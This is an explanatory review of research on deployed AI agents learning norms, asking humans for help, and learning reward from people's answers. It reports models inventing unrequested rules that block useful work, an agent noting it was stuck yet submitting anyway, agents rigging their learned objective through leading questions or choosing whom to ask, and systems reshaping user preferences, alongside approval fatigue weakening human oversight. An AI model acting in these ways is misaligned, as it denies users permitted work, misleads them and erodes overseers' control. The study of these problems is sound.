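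In the care home, an assistant that has to break a norm to learn it would disturb a resident every time it learned a norm about bedrooms, even if it had already watched a nurse scold the cleaner for breaking the same norm.

The models also invented rules, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer did. Claude Opus 5, for example, correctly described how the queue bent to the left, but added that agents must keep clear of the doorways. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, classed 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs as invented. Such rules make an agent more cautious, but they can also stop it from doing useful work, such as carrying medicine through a doorway to someone who needs it.

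The researchers tried to train the missing ability into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, using 33 norms for training and holding back 17 for testing. The model did best when trained both to choose a permitted action and to judge whether another agent's action broke the norm. This raised joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 tests (three for each of the 17 norms).

On separate test questions about the held-out norms, the same model judged other agents' actions correctly 83.6 per cent of the time, up from 53.4 per cent before training. But when it had to learn a norm by taking part in the community, it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. The ability to judge actions from a record of events is apparently not enough to learn a norm by taking part. The result may not hold for larger models, which Li and colleagues did not train.

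They also note that NormGym is simpler than real life. Its norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its other agents follow scripts. In a care home, the nurse may say nothing until the next morning, and the day and night shifts may have different norms. These differences would probably make learning harder, though people there can also explain themselves, unlike the agents in NormGym.

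### Telling a norm from a habit

Many sanctions don't indicate which rule someone broke. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested models in this situation in *Reading the Room*. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only with models that followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response."

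The researchers wrote 48 such norms. The newcomer could not learn them from a record of the last ten discussions alone, even when the researchers used a stronger model as the newcomer. Results improved when they added a component that looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's answers to fit it, but the results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model the component used.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other models personal habits that had nothing to do with the norm. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it copied the habits. Next, they limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used many of those words, such as writing a sonnet first. The models kept copying, whereas children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

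Li and colleagues found less copying in a similar test. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. These cases were easy by design, and the red cross is also easier to interpret because it appears right after the offending move, while "No response." could refer to anything in a long answer. An assistant in the care home would get both kinds of sanction. If people stop talking to it, it may start copying whatever the popular nurses do.

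### Why groups keep arbitrary norms

Real groups have many arbitrary norms, so tests with made-up words are more realistic than they may seem. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish between important rules and "silly rules". Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, gives nobody a material benefit.

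Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a people in Brazil. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep the finished arrows warm. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 and used nine. A robot that learned only what makes an arrow fly would skip most of this work. The other men mock one man who uses bright feathers and much longer shafts.

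Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain how silly rules could help a group. In their model, members benefit from important rules only if enough others will punish violations, and nobody knows how many will. Members leave if they come to expect a loss. Silly rules give them extra chances to see who enforces rules, without the risk that important rules carry. If enforcement does not lower members' payoffs, the value of perfect information about how many members punish falls to zero as silly rules come to dominate, because everyone can already tell how many do.

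In their simulations, when agents lost little by showing they were willing to punish, groups with many silly rules survived unfounded doubts about enforcement better than groups with few. They also broke up faster when enforcement had actually collapsed, which is the right response because membership had become worthless. When agents lost a lot by showing they were willing to punish, groups with many silly rules fell apart quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a related benefit for agents that learn by trial and error.

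Suppose the care home has a silly rule against wearing slippers to dinner. If the assistant brings the father to dinner in his slippers and nobody objects, other residents might wonder whether anyone would stop a stranger from entering their rooms. This depends on the model's assumption that a member punishes either every violation or none. Real people may well ignore the slippers but still stop a stranger from entering a bedroom.

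Some arbitrary norms have no hidden use. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three agents that started with no norms came to share several, many of them pointless. The researchers attributed this to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believed in.

### From a norm to a value

Even if the assistant is now sure that only nurses may enter a resident's room after eight, it still doesn't know which value an entry would harm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, a norm is a function that takes a history of situations and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. The attribution function δ(s, a, v) also takes a value as input. A norm doesn't, so the assistant can't work out the output of δ from the norm alone.

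The norm about bedrooms could serve several purposes, which have different implications for other actions:

| Why the home has the norm | The resident is awake and invites the assistant in | The assistant listens through the door |
|---|---|---|
| To protect residents' privacy | No harm | Harm |
| To let residents sleep | No harm | No harm |
| To keep freshly disinfected floors clean | Harm | No harm |

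The cleaner's scolding is equally likely under all three explanations, so it makes each more probable but doesn't help the assistant choose between them. More scoldings like it wouldn't help either. The assistant needs to see a case where the explanations predict different reactions, such as when a resident invites someone in. It can also ask the nurse why the norm exists, which is often quicker. She may answer that they have always done it that way, in which case the norm may not protect any of these values.

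Even then, breaking it can do harm. Silly rules have no direct material benefit, but people may value other things, such as belonging or respect. The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, so a robot that used those feathers for arrows could offend people deeply without making anyone materially worse off.

The assistant also has to decide when to follow a norm. Suppose the father falls in his room at half past nine, and no nurse is nearby. An assistant that has learned only the norm will stay outside. If it also knows that the norm exists to let residents sleep, it can tell that the norm gives no reason to leave him on the floor. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes rules as stored results of the agreements people would reach if they bargained over each case. An agent that understands this can return to the underlying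 interests when circumstances change, for example when an "emergency vehicles only" sign is still up after the emergency has ended.

The agent can only guess at a norm's purpose, and it may guess wrong. An assistant that sets aside any norm it sees no purpose in would break every silly rule, along with any important rule whose purpose it had missed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and work out new norms by agreement when that is worth the effort. For the assistant, this could mean staying out of bedrooms by default, but going in after a fall while calling a nurse.

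An agent also can't tell from sanctions whether a norm is good for the people it affects, so it can learn a harmful local norm in the same way as a useful one. An act that draws no sanction may still be harmful. A resident who sleeps through the cleaner's visit can't object to what she does, and one with dementia may not be able to tell anyone that he minded. If the assistant learns only from visible reactions, it will learn most about the wishes of people who are awake, alert and willing to complain.

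## How much questioning does safety require, and how much does it cost?

An agent can learn a lot by trial and error if people can correct its mistakes. But it has to avoid irreparable mistakes every time, and the chance of doing so shrinks with each decision. If each decision independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing no irreparable harm, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without any is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

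Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions, each with an independent one in 1,000 risk of failure, and that asking a person removes the risk from a decision. To have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding any failure, the agent can make only 51 decisions alone and must ask about the other 949. It can ask less only if its own decisions become safer. If the risk fell to one in 100,000 per decision, it could make all 1,000 alone and still have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding failure. The amount of questioning that safety requires therefore depends on how much the agent learns from each answer about later cases.

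### Two theorems about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove two theorems about this. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor follows a policy, meaning a rule m that picks an action for every situation. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds minus its own:

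regret = Π μ(x, mentor's action) − Π μ(x, agent's action), multiplied over all rounds

The agent never observes μ, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns from the mentor alone. To make that possible, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

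|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The first theorem shows that the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows if the share of rounds in which it asks a question falls towards zero. A regret of 1 means that the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs an environment whose possible situations are divided into many sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If L is 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. Together, these risks leave the agent with about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

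This is a worst case. Any agent that cuts back its questions would fail in at least one possible environment, but it may do much better in others.

The second theorem covers easier environments, in which the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question can then approach zero. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "tell the daughter once her father has missed k doses" allows either answer in a single situation. But no rule in the class has the agent tell her after two missed doses and keep quiet after five, so the VC dimension is 1. In the environment from the first proof, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

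A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations vary somewhat randomly. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Both are standard conditions for learning in settings where no mistake is irreparable. Plaut and colleagues therefore conclude that if an agent could learn a class of policies in such a setting, it can also learn that class when mistakes may be catastrophic, provided it can ask for help.

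*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, which is only the work's first theorem.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm behind the second theorem gives a weight to each candidate policy on a list. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. In the other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes. If that case is similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

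The weights keep mistakes few, and the similarity check keeps them from being serious. Suppose that under the chosen policy the assistant would tell the daughter that her father has had a fall. If the most similar case in which he said "tell her" was a missed vitamin tablet, the fall is unfamiliar and the assistant asks him first, but if that case was another fall last week, the assistant tells her.

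The 2024 model compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations, even if the agent's own actions brought those situations about. Suppose the assistant's message leads the daughter to move her father into a care home. The assistant may behave impeccably after the move, even though the mentor would never have caused it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state and may take a different path. Under similar assumptions, it shows that the agent's average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which it asks questions both approach zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many states and nobody ever resets the agent.

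"Approach zero" can mean very slowly. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and the other factors in the bound, the share of rounds with a question falls to one in ten after this many rounds:

| Features (n) | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
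| 5 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10²² |

An assistant that makes 100 decisions a day would take 27 years to make a million. The theorem gives an upper bound, so an agent in an orderly household might need far fewer questions, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Do value judgements meet the assumptions?

The mentor in both papers follows one fixed policy, but the father may withdraw an agreement he made last month. His old answers then stay in the record, and the similarity check finds a close match in exactly the cases where the assistant should ask again. Designers could add the date as a feature, so that old answers no longer count as close matches. But then familiar situations would keep becoming unfamiliar, and the questions might never become less frequent.

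Local generalization is also doubtful for values. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they reply, a better description of the two spots would not treat them as similar. That reply helps less with values. A text to the daughter at home and the same text to her car, which reads messages aloud to her passengers, look nearly identical but differ greatly for her father's privacy. A similarity measure that separates them has to reflect which differences matter for privacy, and working that out is much of the attribution problem.

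The guarantees are also only relative to what the mentor would do. If the father would hide a dangerous symptom from everyone, an assistant that matches him perfectly will hide it too. The assistant also needs him to be available, and he is often asleep.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its mentor only shows an action. The father can also give a reason, such as his daughter's nervous driving, which applies even to cases that look nothing like this one. A real person's answers may therefore reduce later questions faster than the bounds suggest.

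The discouraging theorem applies to value questions more readily than the encouraging one, because learning generally gets harder when their assumptions fail. Neither theorem gives the number of questions a household needs, but both support asking about unfamiliar cases first, and both are good reason to distrust an agent that already asks no questions a week after deployment.

### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

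The theorems are about the number of questions, but in a long task an answer may also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested this with 84 task variants and over 6,000 runs. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). Each variant lacked some information about the goal, the input data, a constraint or the background.

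The agents could not ask for it. Instead, the researchers sent it to them after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that a fully informed run usually took. This separates the effect of timing from an agent's skill at noticing that something is missing. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
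|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

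On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but agents that learned it 70 per cent of the way through the task did no better than those that never learned it. In one task, the user wanted a file for use in spreadsheets. Most agents that learned this halfway through had already committed to another format and had to discard three to five actions.

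The abstract overstates these results in two ways. It says that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never supplying it, but on SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints still helped when supplied 90 per cent of the way through the task. It also says that information about goals loses nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the task, but even on MCP-Atlas, about a quarter of the gain remained at 30 per cent.

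One weakness of the SWE-Bench Pro figures is that a fully informed run took a single action in some code tasks, so all five messages arrived at the first step, including those meant to be late. Each of those three rows also covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely, even with full instructions, that timing made little visible difference.

All of these were gaps in task instructions, not questions about values. Work in the wrong format accumulates gradually, and the agent can redo it. The message to the daughter is a single act that nobody can undo, so her father's answer keeps its full value until the assistant sends the message, and then has none for that message. The value would decline more gradually if the assistant were phoning several relatives to arrange a visit around his health, because each call would reveal a little more.

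The researchers also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the prompt had told all three models that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the session, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, but every task had information missing, so its rate isn't obviously too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11 per cent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 per cent, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show that asking less helps.

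### Missed gaps and wasted questions

To tell whether an agent asks too much or too little, one needs to know which questions it should have asked. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore took 300 coding and database tasks and planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing threshold, an ambiguous term or two conflicting instructions. For example, a database task might include the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps.

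These are the results for the database tasks, again counting a task as complete if one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
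| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model completed more than 9.4 per cent of the coding tasks when it had to ask. The GPT models mostly missed gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of them on the database tasks but wasted nearly two-thirds of its questions.

The drop in completed tasks makes the models' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent has to fill every gap to complete a task. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, a model that finds each one independently with probability 0.61 will find them all in about 15 per cent of attempts. The share of gaps found is a better measure of judgement, though it is still low.

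An agent may notice a gap and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. In 45 per cent of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 strayed from what the user wanted, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. For the home-care assistant, this would mean noting that the father's agreement is unclear and then sending the message.

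Training can help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that concerned a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that did not. A bonus at the end grew with the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. But the rewards contain a judgement about people's time that a tired user might not share. Even without the final bonus, asking a question raises the model's expected reward if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being useful, so the model learns to accept up to three wasted questions for each useful one.

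*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks in three benchmarks, producing the variants that the timing study used, and compared how much models gained from asking questions. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised the completion rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, though GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing.

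Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The gain here is in the average share of each task completed, compared with runs in which the model could not ask:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting there waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

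Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 questions added only 2.3. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that an instruction not to bother people removes useful questions along with useless ones. A daughter who tells the assistant she is busy may hear less about things she would have wanted to know.

### What questions do to the people who answer them

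Too many questions interrupt people, delay the task and, as Pu and colleagues point out, may erode trust. Neither their benchmark nor the one by Trinh and colleagues measures these effects, because both use simulated users, who don't get tired or annoyed.

Research on interruptions gives some idea of the burden an agent's questions place on people. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey showed in 2004 that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. Gloria Mark and colleagues found in 2008 that interrupted people worked faster but under more stress. Measuring only the minutes lost would therefore miss part of this burden. Both studies concerned people at work, and being woken by a question about one's medication is probably worse.

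Frequent questions can also make the answers less reliable. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this caused "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* says Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

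Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. During a coding session, researchers replaced one request shown to each of 1,053 paid testers with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

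The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who saw many requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic also used these figures to argue for replacing approval requests with an automated check. Still, testers missed so many commands that the number would have to be much lower in a more realistic setting for constant approval to look safe.

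An agent asks most when it is new, so by the time it reaches a case that matters, its mentor may have fallen into the habit of saying yes. This undermines the theorems' assumption that the mentor's thousandth answer is as good as the first.

Habit also reduces the value of a question. In the earlier calculation for the missed tablet, a perfect answer was worth 3.0. If the father approves every request he agrees with but notices only a share c of those he would object to, the question is worth 3.0 × c. That is 0.41 if he is as inattentive as the average tester, and 0.15 if he is as inattentive as the testers after 50 requests, which is less than the 0.2 deducted for asking in that example. A question he reads properly is worth 20 times as much as one of those. He would probably read a request with his daughter's name in it more carefully than a programmer reads a routine command, but the assistant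 shouldn't rely on that if it asks him something every hour.

### Ways to ask less

#### Batching

An agent can interrupt less by saving its questions and asking several at once, but it may not know what to ask until it has started work. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in a database task when it could see the database, but 11 per cent when it could see only the task description. A long interview when the assistant is first deployed would have the same problem. Batches also produce clumsy questions. When Pu and colleagues used a language model to find faults in the agents' questions, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

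A nightly conversation about things that can wait seems a reasonable compromise. It delays answers, so it doesn't suit a missed dose of a drug the father needs within hours. He may also start saying yes to the whole list.

An assistant can also ask about a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, against 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Plans may contain more to object to, but people evidently read some of them. The assistant could ask, "If you miss a tablet, shall I remind you twice, then call the nurse, and not contact your daughter?" The father would see how the steps fit together, but he would be agreeing before he knows what the evening will be like.

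#### Remembered answers

The assistant can store the father's answer and reuse it in similar cases. This saves the most questions when his views are stable, but the assistant takes longer to notice when they change. Other people can also tamper with a stored answer.

How long the assistant should rely on an answer depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each week that he stops agreeing to messages about his tablets. With the utilities used earlier, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 98 per cent sure, so it should ask again after about two weeks. For news about his crossword, where the threshold was 80 per cent, the same weekly chance would let an answer stand for about 22 weeks, so a single expiry date would not suit both. Asking him about his tablets every two weeks might become a formality, and it would then be better to ask after events that could have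 changed his mind, such as a quarrel with his daughter.

#### Standing permissions

A standing permission covers a whole category of actions, including cases that neither the user nor the agent has seen. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. Many of these rules were very broad, such as Anthropic's example of allowing anything that runs through Python, which in practice allows almost any command. 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

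The father's consent to "anything medical" is a permission of this kind. It spares him many questions, but he hands over decisions he may not have known he was making. With a narrower permission, such as "tell my daughter about hospital visits until Christmas", he would hand over fewer decisions but have to answer more questions. The assistant could also apply the rule about unfamiliar situations within the permission and ask the first time it encounters a new kind of medical news.

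#### Automated checks

Anthropic's remedy, auto mode, has a second program review each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the test with dangerous commands, the program blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so having them approve everything as well would have added very little protection.

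This works because a command that wipes a database is dangerous for nearly everyone. Whether the message to the daughter is private depends on her father, and a program can't tell that from the message. An automated check could still help by stopping any message about his health to a person he has never discussed, and asking him only about those messages.

#### Stepping in instead of approving

People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, and experienced users seem to do this more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 to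 9 per cent.

People can leave a task running if the agent acts without asking and they step in only when needed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. But stepping in protects people only if they are watching and can still undo what the agent did. The father could let the assistant rearrange his reminders without asking and correct any mistakes at breakfast. For a message to his daughter, the assistant could show him a draft ten minutes before sending it. He might doze off in his chair and miss the draft, so the assistant should cancel the message if he doesn't respond.

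## Can an agent steer the answers it learns from?

An agent that asks people questions also decides whom to ask, how to word each question and when to ask. These choices do little harm if the agent has nothing to gain from one answer over another. But an agent that pursues an objective while still learning it from the answers does have something to gain. Some objectives are easier to achieve than others, so the agent scores higher when the answers point to an easy one.

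Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who may become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to value, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

### Three kinds of learning

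Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it knows about its parents:

| What the child knows | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but it can't tell on which career | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer with even odds, independently of the other | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
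| She will say "banker" and he will say "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child gets the same answer whichever one it asks. The learning process is uninfluenceable, because what the child learns depends only on facts outside its control. If the child knows that the parents disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother. This makes the process riggable, because the child's choice shifts what it will learn on average.

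If the parents answer independently, the child can't shift the average answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In one of the four possible families, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". No fact about that family settles which career is right. It depends on which parent the child asks, though the child can't predict what either will say.

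Both properties have a precise form. Let π be the agent's policy, h the full history of what it does and observes, and R a reward function, which scores outcomes. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function after each history. It is unriggable if the average reward function

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R, summed over h and R,

is the same for every policy, at every point in the process. It is uninfluenceable if each possible world μ fixes how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in:

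P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show how an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its objective is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the objective but not the side, so that it scores when its opponent wins. The chance that its objective ends up as "white wins" is one half either way, so the choice doesn't change the average objective. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its objective and deliberately loses.

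Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the independent parents show. However, for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if one allows enough possible worlds. The construction may need strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's for the family in which both parents say "banker". Since the averages match, the agent's best behaviour is the same, so the chess agent would still throw the game. An uninfluenceable process therefore guarantees that the agent can't change its objective, but not that the objective is the one people meant.

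Riggable learning can also lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, by choosing an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 whichever career it ends up valuing. A child who knows that she will say "banker" still asks her, because it then scores 9, while asking the father would bring only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes such a sacrifice under an unriggable process, but that under any riggable process it does so after some relabelling of the reward functions.

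### Learning what someone would have said

Their remedy is to have the agent learn what people would have said under a fixed policy that the designers choose. They illustrate this with a message in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own message. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own message, because that doesn't change what that person would have written.

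They tested this in a small grid, where agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 training runs. Money lay one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in another. The father stood one step away and the mother two. Every step lowered the score by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's objective was whatever the mother would say, and the researchers also scored the ordinary agent by her answer:

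| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, even odds on which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

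In the first case, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it could already predict, because only a spoken answer can set its objective. In the second, it asks neither parent. Without an answer, its objective is an even mix of the two careers, under which the money is worth 5. Either parent's answer would reduce that value to zero.

The counterfactual agent scores higher partly because the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and built that agent around it. The results are more useful for showing that the ordinary agent fails by asking pointless questions, asking the more convenient person, or asking nobody.

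### The assistant's choice of person, wording and moment

The home-care assistant is in the child's position if its designers score it by whatever people tell it. The daughter wants to hear about missed tablets, so she will probably say that the message does no harm. The father may disagree, but he might give in if the assistant asks when he is tired or words the question so that yes is the easy answer. Wording can sway people even when nobody intends it to, but here swaying them would also raise the assistant's score.

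Suppose there is an even chance that he would mind his daughter knowing. As in the earlier example, telling her is worth 4 if he wouldn't mind and −10 if he would, and saying nothing when he would mind is worth 0. A plain question gets an accurate answer. A leading question gets a yes whenever he wouldn't mind, and also in 40 per cent of the cases in which he would:

| | Plain question | Leading question |
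|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 70% |
| Value if his answer settles whether he minds | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Value if whether he minds is a fact and his answer is evidence | 2.0 | 0 |

If the designers let the father's words define the right outcome, the assistant does better with the leading question. If they treat his words as evidence about something that doesn't depend on what he says, the leading question removes the whole gain, because the assistant would send some messages that he minds. The father and the questions are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the designers count as success.

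A counterfactual version of the assistant could use the answer he would have given the nurse if she had asked him a standard question and the assistant had never raised the subject. The assistant would then gain nothing by asking a leading question. But usually nobody hears that answer, so the assistant has to estimate it. That answer also leaves out changes of mind that the assistant caused for good reasons, for example by explaining that missing this particular drug is dangerous.

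Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for deployment-time learning, which is useful partly because the father can change his mind. Designers can also reduce the problem by restricting the assistant's choices. They can fix who answers questions about his privacy, write the question themselves and set the time of day it is asked, so that the assistant decides only whether to ask. The assistant could still gain by not asking, like the agent that avoided both parents, so designers would also have to prevent it from sending the message without an answer.

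### When the system changes what people want

Even an honest answer to a plain question may reflect the assistant's influence. Suppose the assistant mentions the father's tablets in front of visitors every day, and after six months he no longer minds who knows. He now sincerely says the message is harmless, but in the first week he might have been appalled to learn how his view would change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences a system can change. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he would rate each further exposure at +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it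 plans more than two steps ahead.

Designers can remove a system's reason to change Bob by fixing his original preferences as its objective. This approach fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy. Fixed preferences can also lock in a view that the person would have outgrown.

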